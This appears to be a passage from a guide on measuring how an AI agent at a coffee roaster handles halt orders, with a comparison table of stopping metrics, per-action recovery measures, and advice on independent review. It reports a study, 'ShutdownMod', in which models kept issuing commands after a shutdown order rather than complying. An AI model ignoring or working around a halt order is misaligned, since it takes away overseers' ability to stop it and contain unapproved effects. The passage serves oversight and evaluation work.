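An agent's stopping time is easy to measure but is little help in judging how well it handled the halt. The table compares the two runs with the earlier timeline, in which the roaster had no specification. All times count from the halt order.

| Measure | No specification | Routine halt | Hard stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time until the agent's process ends | 5 seconds | 60 seconds | 2 seconds |
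| Time until at most 25 tonnes are unprotected | 30 minutes | 30 seconds | 12 minutes |
| Time of the last effect that nobody had approved | 11 hours | 40 minutes | 40 minutes |
| Time to halt | 23 hours | 1 hour | 20 hours |
| Surviving processes after two minutes | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Unresolved items at 18:00 | 4 | 0 | 2 |

The hard stop was better than having no specification, as the other rows show, although it hardly improved the time to halt. Without a specification, the nightly job placed orders from outdated records at 02:00. After the hard stop, the stock records and the nightly job were still unresolved, but they were waiting for an engineer, and the job could not run in the meantime.

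Xu defines further measures for individual actions. An effect is orphaned if the other system has recorded it but the agent's log has no final entry for it. Ambiguous outcomes correspond to the in-doubt actions described earlier. Recovery time runs from the start of recovery until the action has a final status. Across 138 successful recoveries on each platform, the median was 0.28 seconds on Linux and 1.09 seconds on Windows. The roaster's recoveries will usually take far longer because they involve waiting for a supplier to answer the phone.

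The roaster should also count actions that the agent attempts after a halt order, including those that the harness blocks. In *ShutdownMod*, only 17% of the non-compliant responses on one set of software tasks and 29% on another formally refused or postponed the shutdown. Most issued the next command instead, so a count of refusals alone would have left them out.

Staff can improve some of these figures without improving the halt. For example, they could reduce the number of unresolved items by cancelling everything, including a delivery the warehouse needs. So after each real halt, someone who took no part in it should review a few of the decisions and ask the café, the carrier and the supplier whether they were told what they needed to know.
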